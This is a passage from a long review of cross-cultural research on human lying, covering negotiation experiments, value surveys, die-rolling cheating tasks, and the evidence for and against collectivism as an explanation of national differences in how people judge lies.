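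Although collectivist cultures scored higher on deception, the relationship was reversed among individuals. Triandis and colleagues measured allocentrism, a personality trait made up of behaviours typical of collectivist cultures, and found that more allocentric people reported less deception. The two results are compatible because whatever raises a culture's average need not be what distinguishes its members from one another. The higher scores of collectivist cultures are therefore not evidence that a group-minded colleague would be more willing to cheat a customer.

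The result for cultures is less secure than the sample size suggests, because it rests on only eight cultures and one unusual culture could change it considerably. The measure also combined lying with bribery, and a manager who would pay a bribe to win a contract might never misstate a fact. In *Lying, Cheating Foreigners!!*, a 2007 theoretical article, Rivers and Lytle propose that culture affects negotiators partly through the legal environment, company codes and company goals. If courts in one country rarely punish fraud, negotiators there may deceive more even if they dislike lying as much as people elsewhere do.

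Because the negotiation was international, participants probably imagined negotiating with a foreigner. Participants from collectivist cultures may have scored higher because they are more willing to deceive anyone in business, or because they are more willing to deceive outsiders in particular. Researchers have to vary who the other negotiator is to distinguish these explanations.

### Teammates and rivals

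Glac and colleagues studied deception in bargaining with real money, though only in the United States. They gave 42 members of a university sports team $6 each and had them offer a share to a teammate. If the teammate rejected the offer, neither would get anything. The students knew the teammate had been told only that the total was between $2 and $10, so they could pretend to have less than $6. The students then repeated the exercise with a supposed member of a rival university's team.

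On average, the students understated the total by $0.83 to the teammate and by $1.45 to the rival. This lie was more serious than Anna's lie about what she would accept, because the amount of money to divide is closer to a material fact.

However, every student dealt with the teammate first. By the second round, some may have become bolder or realised that lying was easy, which could explain part of the difference. The researchers could have checked for this if half the students had started with the rival.

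The students also chose a reason why the other person should accept. Thirteen gave the teammate a false reason, such as that they had split the money equally, and 15 gave one to the rival. Glac and colleagues think that students who felt they had treated a teammate unfairly lied again to appear fair. The published figures support this when the first lie was small, but when a student had understated the total by more than about $2.40, those who considered their offer fairer were more likely to add a false reason. Neither pattern is well established, because only 13 students gave teammates a false reason.

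### Bargaining with foreigners

For a comparison of countries, the most informative experiment is by Yang, De Cremer and Wang, which Cambridge Judge Business School's *More or less ethical* (2015) describes. They asked 389 Americans and 421 Chinese people to imagine selling excavators for a company in Illinois or Hunan that would make a loss without the sale. The buyer was either Justin Adams in the United States or Jia Liu in China. Participants rated how likely they would be to use each of 16 questionable tactics on a scale from 1 to 7. Their averages were:

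| Participants | American buyer | Chinese buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Americans | 2.75 | 3.00 |
| Chinese | 3.92 | 4.06 |

Americans were more willing to use the tactics on a Chinese buyer than on an American one, especially false promises and inappropriate information gathering. The Chinese were slightly less willing to use them on an American buyer than on a Chinese one, especially false promises and attacks on the buyer's network, but their overall difference was only marginally significant.

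Only the Americans treated the foreigner worse, which does not fit the idea that people in collectivist cultures are especially ready to deceive outsiders. The buyer's nationality also mattered much less than the participant's. Changing the buyer's nationality shifted the average by 0.25 points among the Americans and 0.14 among the Chinese, while the Americans and Chinese differed by 1.31 points when each dealt with a compatriot.

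De Cremer attributes the shifts to stereotypes. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *Are your negotiation tactics ethical?* (2016), he suggests that negotiators relax their ethics when the other side's country has a reputation for dishonesty. According to the article, Transparency International's corruption index ranked the United States 17th and China 100th. De Cremer's explanation agrees with Gaspar and colleagues' observation that people find deception more acceptable when they expect to be deceived. An American who expects false promises from Jia Liu may feel freer to make them too.

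Even with a foreign buyer, the Chinese were on average 0.92 points more willing than the Americans to use the tactics. This does not support the possibility, raised in the same article, that the Chinese were the more honest group because they behaved better towards foreigners and the Americans behaved worse.

If each side were adopting what it believed to be the other's rules, Americans dealing with Jia Liu should have moved a long way towards the Chinese average, but they moved only about a fifth of the way. They may have known little about how people bargain in Hunan, or been unwilling to abandon their own standards. Physical distance may also have mattered. It is harder to attack the professional network of a buyer on another continent, which could explain why the Chinese were less inclined to try it on an American.

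Nationality may also be a poor way to separate insiders from outsiders, since an unknown Chinese buyer is a stranger to a seller in Hunan too. In Rivers's *Negotiating with the Chinese* (2009), Chinese negotiators rated ethically ambiguous tactics as significantly less appropriate when they had a relationship with the other party. Knowing the other party personally seems to have affected their judgments in a way that shared nationality did not in the excavator experiment. Americans may well make the same exception for people they know, as the sports team seems to have done. Rivers's survey concerned Chinese negotiators, so it can't show whether a relationship restrains them more than it restrains Americans.

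## National value surveys and cheating experiments

Most of the studies so far asked students or business people to judge hypothetical lies. National surveys instead ask people of all ages a general question about lying. Economists and psychologists have also let people in many countries lie for real money when nobody could catch them. Both kinds of research deal almost entirely with self-serving lies.

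### The survey question on lying

The World Values Survey and the European Values Study are long-running series of national surveys. Interviewers list acts such as cheating on taxes and lying in your own interest, and ask whether each "can always be justified, never be justified, or something in between". Respondents pick a number from 1 (never) to 10 (always).

The International Household Survey Network's catalogue entry *World Values Survey 1990-1994, Wave 2* (2021) gives answers from 22,125 people in countries including Argentina, Brazil and Switzerland. Of these people, 52% answered "never" and 3.5% "always". About 17% chose 6 or higher, and the average was 2.9. These figures come from raw interview counts and are not estimates for the countries' populations.

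The World Values Survey seems to have asked the question only in that wave, since IHSN's *World Values Survey Official Aggregate 1981-2008* (2013) contains the same 22,125 answers. The European Values Study asked it in all four waves between 1981 and 2008, but the question list in the *European Value Survey Map*, which appears to come from the 2017 wave, has no item on lying. The latest comparable European answers are therefore more than 15 years old.

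Because the question is about lies told in the speaker's own interest, the answers don't show how people judge white lies or modesty lies. Someone can answer "never" and still falsely tell an aunt, "I love this sweater." The question also doesn't specify how serious the lie is, so one respondent may think of a false excuse for being late while another thinks of fraud.

### Differences between countries and over time

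In *Morality in Context*, Storm (2016) analysed the European answers from 48 countries and territories. People who tolerated one kind of cheating tended to tolerate others, so Storm averaged six items into a single score: lying in one's own interest, taking a bribe, cheating on taxes, dodging a fare, claiming benefits wrongly and joyriding. The published country averages combine all six items, so they are only a rough guide to views on lying. In 2008–10 they ranged from 1.35 in Turkey and Northern Cyprus to 3.30 in Belarus, with an overall average of 2.17.

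Country accounted for 8.2% of the variation in these scores, compared with 22% for a second set of items that included abortion, divorce and homosexuality. European countries therefore differ much less in their views on cheating and lying than in their views on sex and family life. Scores can also differ considerably within a country, as in Germany, where the west averaged 2.39 and the east 1.87.

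With other factors held constant, the score fell by 0.017 points per year of age, so a 70-year-old would score about 0.85 points lower than a 20-year-old. By comparison, a typical country differed from the European average by about 0.37 points. Storm attributes the age difference almost entirely to people becoming stricter as they get older, because successive generations gave similar answers at the same age. This makes ageing a more plausible explanation for the age gaps in the 2022 vignette study, though Storm's result comes mainly from Western Europe and does not cover white lies.

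After adjustment for age and other factors, the scores were only 0.12 points higher in 2008–10 than in 1981–84, and the rise was not steady. One British survey suggests a larger change. In 2011, the University of Essex repeated questions from 2000 in an online survey of about 2,000 adults, and only one in three condemned lying in their own interests. The BBC's *UK less honest than decade ago* reports that they were apparently more tolerant of lying than people had been in 2000. If interviewers asked the earlier questions in person, greater frankness online may explain some of the change. Britons have become less tolerant of cheating on taxes, however, with the share who thought it justifiable falling from 7% in 1981 to 1% in 2022, according to King's College London.

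### How the die-rolling task works

Surveys can't show whether people who condemn lying would turn down money for a lie. To measure that, many researchers use a task that Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi published in 2013. Gächter and Schulz (2016), in *Intrinsic Honesty and the Prevalence of Rule Violations across Societies*, used this version:

1. The participant sits alone in a cubicle with a six-sided die in a cup that nobody else can see into.
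2. The participant rolls the die twice and is supposed to report only the first roll.
3. The experimenter pays one unit of money for a reported 1, two for a 2, and so on up to five for a 5. A reported 6 earns nothing.

No one can check an individual report, because a person who claims a 5 may really have rolled a 5. But a large honest group would report each number about a sixth of the time, for an average payment of 2.5 units. If everyone claimed the maximum, the average would be 5.

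The second roll gives participants an excuse. Someone who rolls a 2 and then a 5 can report the 5 and feel that it is not a complete invention. If everyone reported whichever roll paid more, the reports would look like this:

| Payment claimed | Honest group | Group reporting the better of two rolls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (a reported 6) | 16.7% | 2.8% |
| 1 | 16.7% | 8.3% |
| 2 | 16.7% | 13.9% |
| 3 | 16.7% | 19.4% |
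| 4 | 16.7% | 25.0% |
| 5 | 16.7% | 30.6% |
| Average payment | 2.50 | 3.47 |

Researchers can also estimate how many people in a group lied as much as possible and how many were completely honest:

$$\text{maximum liars} = \tfrac{6}{5}\left(\text{share claiming 5} - \tfrac{1}{6}\right)$$

$$\text{fully honest} = 6 \times \text{share reporting a 6}$$

Suppose that 40 of 120 students claim a 5 and 10 report a 6. An honest group would report about 20 fives, so there are 20 too many. Some students, called maximum liars, would claim a 5 whatever they rolled. A sixth of them would have rolled a 5 anyway, so their estimated number is 24, or 20% of the group. Nobody gains by falsely reporting a 6, so the 10 who reported one were almost certainly honest. About a sixth of honest people roll a 6, so an estimated 60 students, or 50%, were honest. The remaining 30% must have been dishonest in some other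 way. The experimenter cannot tell which of the 40 students who claimed a 5 were lying.

### Gächter and Schulz in 23 countries

Gächter and Schulz gave the task to 2,568 students in 23 countries and adjusted the payments to local prices. They compared the results with a country-level index of rule violations that combined corruption, tax evasion and political fraud. The index used 2003 data, at least eight years older than the experiments, so the students could hardly have influenced it.

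Students claimed 3.17 units on average in the 14 countries with below-average rule violations and 3.53 in the other nine. Reports in every country departed from full honesty but were far from the maximum. In 13 countries, they did not differ significantly from the pattern in the right-hand column of the table.

Countries with more rule violations had fewer fully honest students, but no more students who lied as much as they could. The higher claims in these countries therefore seem to come from more students bending the rules a little. Gächter and Schulz think that people judge how much of their own dishonesty they can excuse by how much dishonesty they see around them, and that weak institutions may therefore damage personal honesty.

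The experiment provides stronger evidence that students claimed more in countries with more rule violations than that the violations caused them to do so. Students could not have caused the 2003 corruption figures, but their parents' generation may have passed on habits that affect both corruption and the students' reports. Countries with fewer rule violations also tended to be more individualist, and students in individualist countries claimed less. With only 23 countries, it is hard to say how much rule violations and individualism each matter.

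The least precise national figures are the estimates of the share of fully honest students, which ranged from 4% to 87%. There were only about 112 students per country, and the formula multiplies the share of reported sixes, and therefore its sampling error, by six. For a typical country, the margin of error is about 30 percentage points either way.

### Mann and colleagues in five countries

Mann and colleagues (2016) came to nearly the opposite conclusion. In their Behavioral Scientist article, *Does Culture Shape Our Underlying Tendencies Toward Dishonesty?*, they describe testing more than 2,000 people in China, Colombia, Germany, Portugal and the United States. In each country they recruited students at public universities and members of the public in coffee shops.

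Participants rolled a virtual die 20 times on an iPad. Before each roll, they silently chose the top or the bottom of the die. After seeing both numbers, they reported their choice and earned about 10 cents for each dot on that side. If the top showed a 2 and the bottom a 5, a person who had chosen the top could earn an extra 30 cents by claiming to have chosen the bottom.

An honest group would report the better side about 50% of the time. Participants reported it 58% of the time, which means they lied on roughly 16% of the rolls that went against them. Only a few people claimed the better side on all or nearly all rolls. *What Deters Crime?*, which uses data from the same task, gives national figures from 56% in Portugal to 60% in the United States. Mann and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between cheating and either corruption or cultural values, and concluded that people in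 different countries are similarly dishonest at their core. Differences within countries were larger, with students cheating more than the coffee-shop customers everywhere except Portugal.

### Why the conclusions differ

Both teams found some cheating everywhere and much less than participants could have got away with. They disagree about whether countries differ. A rough way to compare the results is to set honesty at 0% and the most cheating possible at 100%:

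| Study | Honest average | National averages | Share of possible cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gächter and Schulz, 23 countries | 2.5 units | 2.96 to 3.96 units | 18% to 58% |
| Mann and colleagues, 5 countries | 50% | 56% to 60% | 12% to 20% |

Part of the wider range in the first row is due to chance, because the national samples were smaller and more numerous. Gächter and Schulz's comparison between countries with fewer rule violations (27% on the same scale) and countries with more (41%) is more reliable.

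Mann and colleagues also had little chance of detecting a link with corruption. With only five countries, a correlation has to reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant. Their sample did not include countries like Georgia or Tanzania, which had the most rule violations in the larger study. Their results show that any differences among the five countries are small on this task, but are weak evidence against a moderate worldwide link.

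Other researchers have also had mixed results. Hugh-Jones (2016), in *Honesty, beliefs about honesty, and economic growth in 15 countries*, found large differences between countries, with more honesty in richer and more Protestant ones. Pascual-Ezama and colleagues (2015) asked university students in 16 countries to toss a coin and gave a chocolate to those who reported heads. They found only small and insignificant differences between countries.

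*Are Some Countries More Honest than Others?*, which concerns a tax experiment in Sweden and Italy, suggests that a norm may affect behaviour only when the situation brings it to mind. This could explain why, as the researchers observe, several laboratory studies have found no clear national differences, whereas studies that describe a realistic setting such as tax evasion or bribery have found predictable ones. It does not explain Gächter and Schulz's results, since their task was abstract. But it fits a survey by Garcia-Rada, Mann and Hornuf, who asked people how likely they were to behave dishonestly in eight areas of life and found that the differences between countries depended on the area.

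### Stated tolerance and actual cheating

People who condemn cheating cheat less in these experiments, but the link is weak. Gächter and Schulz asked students how justifiable they found various acts of cheating. Students with stricter views claimed less money, even after controlling for rule violations in their country, but all the factors in that analysis together explained only 2% of the variation in claims.

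Such a low figure is partly unavoidable, because with one roll per person most of the variation in claims is luck. Twenty rolls measure each person better, but *What Deters Crime?* still reports a correlation of only 0.08 between cheating on the die task and people's own estimates of how likely they were to commit seven illegal acts. The correlation was 0.26 in the United States and 0.20 in Germany, mainly because of the students there, and not significant in China, Colombia or Portugal. However, *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2023) cites studies that link cheating on the task to some real misconduct, such as fare-dodging on public transport and missing work without a reason.

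A country's stated standards do not always predict how often people there break rules. Of the 13 countries in both Storm's analysis and the 23-country experiment, Georgia and Turkey had the most rule violations, yet their respondents were the least tolerant of cheating and lying. In Caucasus Research Resource Centers' *Knowledge of and attitudes toward the EU in Georgia, 2009* (2009), 70% of Georgians likewise answered that lying for one's own benefit is never justified. The two measures agree better elsewhere. The Czech Republic, Slovakia, Poland and Lithuania had both more rule violations and more tolerant respondents than Britain or the Netherlands. Georgians may sincerely condemn what they often see around them, or they may be more reluctant to admit tolerance to an interviewer.

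### Beliefs about other nations' honesty

People are bad at guessing how honest other nations are. Mann and colleagues asked a separate group in each of their five countries to predict the results of the die task. These groups predicted that participants would report the better side 70% of the time, which implies lying on 40% of unlucky rolls, when the actual figure was 16%. They also expected large national differences, in line with their impressions of corruption, and thought their compatriots would cheat the most.

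Hugh-Jones found no correlation between how honest people expected participants from 15 countries to be and how honest those participants were. One cause was self-projection, people's tendency to assume that others would act as they would. Gächter and Schulz's results suggest that corruption in a country is related to its people's honesty, so someone who judges honesty by corruption may be exaggerating a real difference. Even so, a negotiator who expects a foreign buyer to lie because of the country's reputation is relying on poor evidence.

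### Lies to an experimenter

*The dual-process approach to human sociality* (2019) points out that the victim of a false report in these tasks is the experimenter. The participant has no relationship with the experimenter to protect, and the lie spares nobody's feelings. A student's honesty about die rolls may differ from their honesty with friends. For example, someone who reports every roll truthfully may still praise a friend's bad cooking. In its coverage of the five-country study, the psychology news site PsyPost explains that similar behaviour in a task relatively free of cultural norms does not imply equal dishonesty everywhere else.

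The experimenter is also an outsider. Gächter and Schulz cite the idea that people in individualist societies feel moral responsibilities towards a wider range of people. If so, students in collectivist countries may have claimed more because they felt less responsibility towards a stranger, and they might not cheat a relative in the same way. To test this, researchers could tell some participants that the money came from the laboratory and others that it came from a classmate's share.

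Holm and Kawagoe (2010) did have participants send true or false messages to another player, and they found no difference in average truth-telling between Sweden and Japan. But the other player was an opponent in a game. Experiments in which the lie benefits someone else come a little closer to lies told for another person's sake. *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment* reports more dishonesty when a lie helps a charity at no cost to the participant. However, the charity receives money, whereas Lin's aunt is only misled about her sweater.

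## How far individualism and collectivism explain the differences

Collectivism is the usual explanation for findings such as the higher ratings that Chinese adults give to white lies like Lin's about the sweater. The explanation combines three claims:

1. People in some countries are more collectivist than people in others.
2. More collectivist people care more about harmony.
3. People who care more about harmony find certain lies more acceptable.

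Most studies of lying do not test whether collectivism explains the differences they find. Researchers usually compare ratings from two countries and attribute any difference to collectivism because of the countries' reputations. Matsumoto (2018), in *Time to rethink the common view*, calls such explanations circular and admits to having offered them in earlier work. He argues that researchers have to measure the supposed cause in the people they study and check that it accounts for the difference, or else control it in an experiment.

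### Which countries are more collectivist

Oyserman, Coon and Kemmelmeier, in *Rethinking Individualism and Collectivism*, combined the results of 83 studies that measured individualism, collectivism or both. European Americans were on the whole more individualist and less collectivist than other groups, but not less collectivist than Japanese or Korean participants. Among Asian groups, only Chinese participants differed greatly from European Americans on both traits. Within the United States, European Americans were no more individualist than African Americans or Latinos.

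Collectivism is therefore a more promising explanation for differences between China and North America than for differences between Korea and the United States. Koreans were more willing than Americans to lie for a friend in trouble, but saying they were also more collectivist would be a guess. The evidence is also limited because most of the 83 studies compared two groups of students, who may not be representative of their countries.

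Japan is the most disputed case. In *An Unsupported Common View*, Takano and Osaka reviewed 15 studies comparing Japan with the United States, and 14 did not find the Japanese more collectivist. Takano and Osaka (2018) report a similar result for studies from the next two decades. Even Hofstede's figures, which did much to popularise the contrast, put Japan near the middle. His original survey ranked it 22nd of 40 countries for individualism, according to the book chapter *Japanese Collectivism*, and a later list that Matsumoto cites ranked it 40th of 83.

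Hamamura and Takemura (2018), in *Common view by whom?*, call Takano and Osaka's conclusion misguided and criticise the method of their review. Takano and Osaka replied that all four commentaries on their review agreed that the common view is untenable, which is hard to reconcile with Hamamura and Takemura's wording. Matsumoto takes the middle position that Japanese society may be collectivist in its institutions and shared norms even if Japanese individuals do not describe themselves as more collectivist than Americans do.

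The 2022 vignette study asked participants in Canada, Singapore and China 30 questions about themselves instead of relying on their countries' reputations for individualism or collectivism. The differences were much smaller than a researcher would have assumed from nationality alone. Chinese participants scored higher on collectivism than either other group, but the differences were barely statistically significant (p = 0.043 in each comparison), and country accounted for about 3% of the variation in scores. Canadians and Singaporeans did not differ significantly in collectivism, nor did Canadians and Chinese in individualism.

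### Collectivism and harmony

The best evidence on harmony comes from *Beyond the ‘east–west’ dichotomy*, in which Vignoles, Owe and colleagues surveyed 7,279 adults from 55 cultural groups in 33 nations. They replaced the contrast between independent and interdependent people with seven scales. One scale runs from self-expression to harmony, and its items resemble the choice Lin faces. For example, participants rated how much they say what they think even when it is inappropriate, and how much they hide their feelings to adapt to others.

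The table gives each region's distance from the average of the six regions, in standard deviations. Positive numbers mean more self-expression, and negative numbers mean more harmony.

| Region | Score |
|---|---|
| Latin America | +1.07 |
| Western countries | +0.82 |
| Eastern Europe | +0.20 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | −0.45 |
| Middle East | −0.81 |
| Southern and Eastern Asia | −0.82 |

Groups from more collectivist cultures tended to favour harmony. The correlation between individualism and self-expression was 0.53, so the two share about 28% of their variation. Latin America is the main exception. Hofstede ranked Venezuela and Colombia among the least individualist countries, yet Latin Americans were at least as inclined as Westerners to speak their minds. This makes it less surprising that Ecuadorians approved of polite lies less than white Americans did. Within the West, the British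 samples did not share the general emphasis on self-expression.

Results on another of the seven scales, which runs from self-interest to commitment to others, fit the theory less well. Participants were asked, for example, whether they value good relations with people close to them more than personal achievements. Groups from individualist cultures leaned towards commitment to others, the opposite of what the theory predicts. If people lie for their group out of commitment to those close to them, we might expect more tolerance of such lies in individualist countries.

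Kitayama, who helped develop self-construal theory, later proposed with other researchers that independence and interdependence describe cultures rather than individuals. If so, a culture that is independent in one way should tend to be independent in the others, and the seven scales should all correlate positively across cultures. Vignoles and colleagues also tested this prediction and found correlations ranging from −0.89 to 0.88, almost half of them negative. In a later commentary, *The “common view” and the “cultural binary”* (2018), Vignoles argues that correcting the picture of Japan will achieve little if psychologists keep dividing the world into two kinds of culture.

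### Why national averages can mislead

These correlations compare groups, so they do not show that a more collectivist person cares more about harmony than a less collectivist neighbour does. Inferring something about individuals from group averages is called the ecological fallacy. The following invented example has three people in each of three countries. Each cell gives a person's collectivism score followed by their rating of a lie, both from 1 to 7.

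| Country | Least collectivist person | Middle person | Most collectivist person | National averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 / 3 | 2 / 2 | 3 / 1 | 2 / 2 |
| B | 3 / 5 | 4 / 4 | 5 / 3 | 4 / 4 |
| C | 5 / 7 | 6 / 6 | 7 / 5 | 6 / 6 |

In every country, the most collectivist person tolerates the lie least. The country averages in the last column hide this pattern because they rise together perfectly, which on its own would suggest that collectivism makes people tolerate the lie. Pooling all nine people and ignoring their countries also hides it, giving a positive correlation of 0.6. To see both patterns, a researcher has to analyse differences between countries separately from differences within them.

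*Culture and Deception in Business Negotiations* reports a similar pattern in real data, with opposite results for cultures and individuals. In the invented example, something other than personal collectivism must be raising the ratings in country C, perhaps weak courts or a custom that everyone follows whatever their values.

Even if collectivist individuals in every country approve of white lies more than their less collectivist compatriots do, collectivist countries may not have higher average approval. Schooling or religion could lower the average in those countries.

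### Self-construal and willingness to deceive

Researchers at the University of Hawai'i found that interdependent people were more willing to deceive overall. They measured self-construal instead of inferring it from nationality, so they could compare individuals, which is necessary to test a claim about individuals.

In the National Communication Association's article, Sharkey, a communication researcher at the university, attributes the difference to what each group thinks morality requires. Strongly independent people see lying as a threat to their own integrity, while strongly interdependent people may see a lie that protects others in the group as the most moral choice.

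The results support the general idea but leave two problems. First, participants reported how motivated they would be to deceive, and people can be tempted to do things they think are wrong. Second, interdependent participants did not regard an evasive reply about a co-worker's clothes as deceptive, so they may be more willing to make such remarks without being more tolerant of deception. The second problem matters less for the 2022 vignettes, because the researchers left out statements that participants had mislabelled.

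Sharkey's main illustration also shows how easily writers go back from describing individuals to describing nations. In this imagined exchange, an American tells a Japanese colleague that his presentation was disorganised, while a Japanese businessperson tells an American that she tried her best. Each nationality is given a self-view that researchers had measured in individuals. The Japanese businessperson's remark need not be a lie, since the American may well have tried her best.

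### The mediation test

The 2022 study comes closest to testing the explanation as a whole. Adults in China rated white lies 0.441 points higher than Canadians and Singaporeans combined. The researchers used mediation to divide this gap into a part that runs through measured collectivism (the indirect effect) and a part that does not (the direct effect):

$$\underbrace{0.441}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{0.371}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{0.070}_{\text{indirect}}$$

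The indirect effect is the product of two estimates. The first is how much higher Chinese participants scored on collectivism than the others did, and the second is how much higher participants in the same group rated white lies for each extra point of collectivism. If these were 0.2 and 0.35, the indirect effect would be 0.07. The direct effect is the gap in ratings that would remain between Chinese and other participants with equal collectivism scores.

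Collectivism accounted for about 16% of the gap between China and the other two countries. The 95% confidence interval for the indirect effect runs from 0.022 to 0.134, or roughly 5% to 30% of the gap. The true share may be somewhat larger than the estimate, because questionnaires measure collectivism imprecisely, which usually leads to underestimating a mediator's role. A rough correction based on the questionnaire's reliability of 0.765 would raise the share to about a fifth, so most of the gap would still have some other source.

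Collectivism also did little to explain why individuals disagreed. After the researchers accounted for country and age, collectivism and individualism scores explained another 1.5% of the variation in ratings of white lies.

Neither individualism nor collectivism scores predicted ratings of modesty lies. This surprised the researchers, because earlier studies had linked collectivism to approval of modesty lies among children and adolescents. It also weakens the case that individualism and collectivism explain the differences between countries, because country had a larger effect on ratings of modesty lies than on ratings of white lies.

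The study's collectivism questions covered keeping harmony, seeking advice and staying close to others. The researchers averaged the answers into one score, so the published result doesn't show whether people who valued harmony were more likely to approve of white lies. Someone may score high because they consult their family before big decisions, which has little to do with sparing someone's feelings. Analysing the three parts separately would test the role of harmony more directly.

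### Why mediation does not prove cause

In their mediation analysis, the researchers assumed that living in China makes people more collectivist, and that collectivism then makes them approve of white lies. They surveyed each person only once, so the data can't establish this order. If they had instead assumed that approving of white lies makes people describe themselves as more collectivist, they would probably have found a significant indirect effect in the same data too.

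Participants rated the lies before they answered the questions about themselves, so their ratings may have influenced their answers. Someone who has just approved of Lin's answer to her aunt may be more inclined to rate keeping harmony with others highly.

A third factor, such as age, could also affect both collectivism scores and ratings of white lies. Students scored higher than older adults on collectivism and rated white lies more favourably overall. The mediation model, as the researchers describe it, included country, collectivism and ratings but not age, so part of the 0.070 may reflect age. Collectivism still predicted approval of white lies in a separate analysis that controlled for age, so age can't explain the whole link. Agreeableness or a tendency to choose high numbers on rating scales might explain some of the rest.

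An experiment would give better evidence. Researchers can prompt people to think of themselves as independent or interdependent and see whether their answers change. If an interdependent prompt made both Canadians and Chinese rate Lin's lie more favourably, that would be evidence that self-construal, or how people see themselves in relation to others, affects such judgments. It would not show that self-construal causes the difference between the countries, because a brief prompt may not have the same effect as a lifetime in one place.

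### Individualist countries that differ

The explanation also implies that individualist countries should resemble one another. Parrott tested this in Finland, predicting that Finns would answer more like Americans than like Chinese people and would be the least accepting of deception overall. Neither prediction held. The Finns' ratings were closer to the Chinese ones for lies with good motives and closer to the American ones for lies with bad motives. Parrott concluded that individualism and collectivism do not adequately predict how acceptable people find deception.

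A single individualism–collectivism scale places Finland between China and the United States. That position can't by itself explain why Finns judge lies like Chinese people when the motive is good and like Americans when it is bad. The scale also can't by itself explain why Canadians in the 2019 video study answered more like Chinese participants than like Germans.

### Rival explanations

Researchers have suggested several other cultural differences that might explain the results, but few have tested them on judgments of lying, and even fewer on white lies.

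| Possible explanation | Evidence on lying |
|---|---|
| Power distance | Ecuadorians scored higher than white Americans and were less tolerant of lies |
| Uncertainty avoidance | The same comparison, with the same result |
| Social mobility | Tested on how people reward honesty and punish deception |
| Trust and felt obligation | Tested on the same rewards and punishments |
| Strictness of social norms | Proposed to explain the 2022 ratings, but not tested there |
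| Religion | Tested on self-views; richer and more Protestant countries showed more honesty in one cheating study |

The 2022 study suggests that Chinese adults judged lies less harshly because power distance is high in China and people expect the powerful to conceal things. The Ecuadorian result shows the opposite pattern, so power distance might still matter in China, but it does not consistently go with tolerance of lying.

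Another possible explanation is tightness, or how strictly a society expects people to follow its norms. A lie can make someone appear to have followed a norm, as when a thief denies stealing or a donor modestly denies making a gift. But honesty is also a norm, and a strict society might punish lying more severely. This explanation therefore makes no clear prediction unless researchers specify in advance which norm will have more influence.

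*The cultural dynamics of rewarding honesty and punishing deception* (Wang and Leung, 2010) reports five experiments and offers some of the best-tested alternatives to explanations based on individualism and collectivism. Americans rewarded honesty more than they punished deception, while East Asians did both to a similar degree. Americans' greater social mobility helped explain the difference, as did trust and a sense of obligation.

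Relational mobility, a related idea, is how easily people can leave relationships and form new ones. It could explain white lies without assuming that people value the group above themselves, because someone who can't easily replace an offended friend has more to lose from a blunt truth. However, Wang and Leung studied what people do about honesty and deception, not whether they approve of white lies. In one of their experiments, Americans reacted more strongly to deception when judging it but were readier to act in response to honesty, so a theory that fits one measure may not fit the other.

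Religion and wealth are hard to separate from individualism. Vignoles and colleagues classified their 55 groups as mainly Protestant, Catholic, Orthodox, Muslim or Buddhist, and analysed this religious heritage together with each nation's level of development. Combined, these factors explained between a quarter and virtually all of the differences between cultures on each of the seven scales. People in more developed nations tended towards self-expression, which might lead them to prefer blunt truths, but the researchers did not ask about lying. Wealth alone also does not easily explain the age differences in China. Older Chinese adults grew up in a much poorer country than today's students did, yet they approved less of white lies and more of blunt truths.

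### What collectivism can still explain

Some of the 84% of the gap that collectivism scores did not account for could still be due to collectivism in institutions and customs, because a self-report questionnaire may miss much of what makes a society collectivist. People in China, for example, may approve of a white lie because everyone around them expects it, whatever their own values are. But the 84% also includes the effects of everything else that differs between the countries, and three countries are far too few to separate those effects from collectivism's.

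A better defence is that collectivism predicts attitudes to some lies and not others, as the harmony argument implies. In the 2022 study, people with higher collectivism scores were more approving of white lies, but their scores did not predict ratings of lies that hid theft or adultery. If they had simply been lenient, or tended to give high ratings, they should have rated those lies more favourably too. Similarly, in the Hawai'i research, interdependent people were more willing to deceive for others than for themselves. If collectivism predicts attitudes only to certain lies, Bai's finding that Americans were more tolerant of lies in general is not a serious objection.

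Modesty lies remain a problem for this explanation because the harmony argument applies to them too, so collectivism should predict approval of them. Modesty may be a separate norm, and the ratings of older Chinese adults give this some support. But then collectivism would not explain the kind of lie on which Canada, Singapore and China differed most.

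## Measurement problems in comparing answers across countries

Two countries' average ratings can differ even when people in both think the same way about lying. Translation, habits in using rating scales and the choice of stories can all create a gap or hide a real one. Researchers can check for most of these problems, sometimes with data they already have.

### What people call a lie

The linguists Coleman and Kay (1981) treated "lie" as a word that fits some cases better than others, as "bird" fits a robin better than a penguin. In their account, it fits best when a statement is false, the speaker believes it is false, and the speaker intends to deceive. They wrote eight stories, one for each combination of these elements. In one, a nurse who has mixed up two patients' charts gives a doctor the wrong answer in good faith, so only the first element is present. In another, a girl who wants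 to avoid a test says she is sick and then turns out to have a fever. Her statement is true, but she believed it was false and meant to deceive.

Adha (2023), in *A Cross-Cultural Investigation of the Conception of Lie*, gave versions of these stories to 102 Indonesians, 81 Chinese, 110 Hungarians and 119 Russians. Scores ran from 1 (certainly not a lie) to 7 (certainly a lie). The story of the mistaken nurse averaged 5.44 among Mandarin speakers, compared with 2.97 among the English speakers in the original study.

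A simple way to estimate how much an element counts is to take the average score of the four stories that contain it and subtract the average of the four that don't. Adha's published averages give these results:

| Language | Statement is false | Speaker believes it false | Speaker intends to deceive |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| Hungarian | 0.8 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| Russian | 1.3 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
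| Mandarin | 2.2 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Indonesian | 3.1 | 0.7 | 1.4 |

Speakers of all five languages give intent about equal weight. They disagree over whether a lie has to be false or whether the speaker only has to believe it is false. Adha concludes that Indonesian and Chinese speakers disregard the speaker's belief, but this is a little too strong, since that belief still adds 0.7 points.

The result for China is uncertain. Erut (2021), in *Lying*, used the same basic stories with 1,307 people in ten countries and did not reproduce the rankings from earlier studies. In China, falsity, belief and intent had about equal weight. Erut points out that earlier researchers ranked the stories by their averages without testing whether the differences were larger than chance would produce. There was also only one story for each combination of the three elements, so a high score for the nurse may partly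 reflect her carelessness; one of Adha's Chinese respondents commented only that she should quit.

Differences in what "lying" means across languages are a bigger problem for surveys that use the word without a story than for vignette studies, because survey respondents may have different acts in mind. In a vignette where Lin tells her aunt that she loves a sweater she finds ugly, Lin knows the statement is false and wants to be believed, so speakers of different languages should all recognise a lie.

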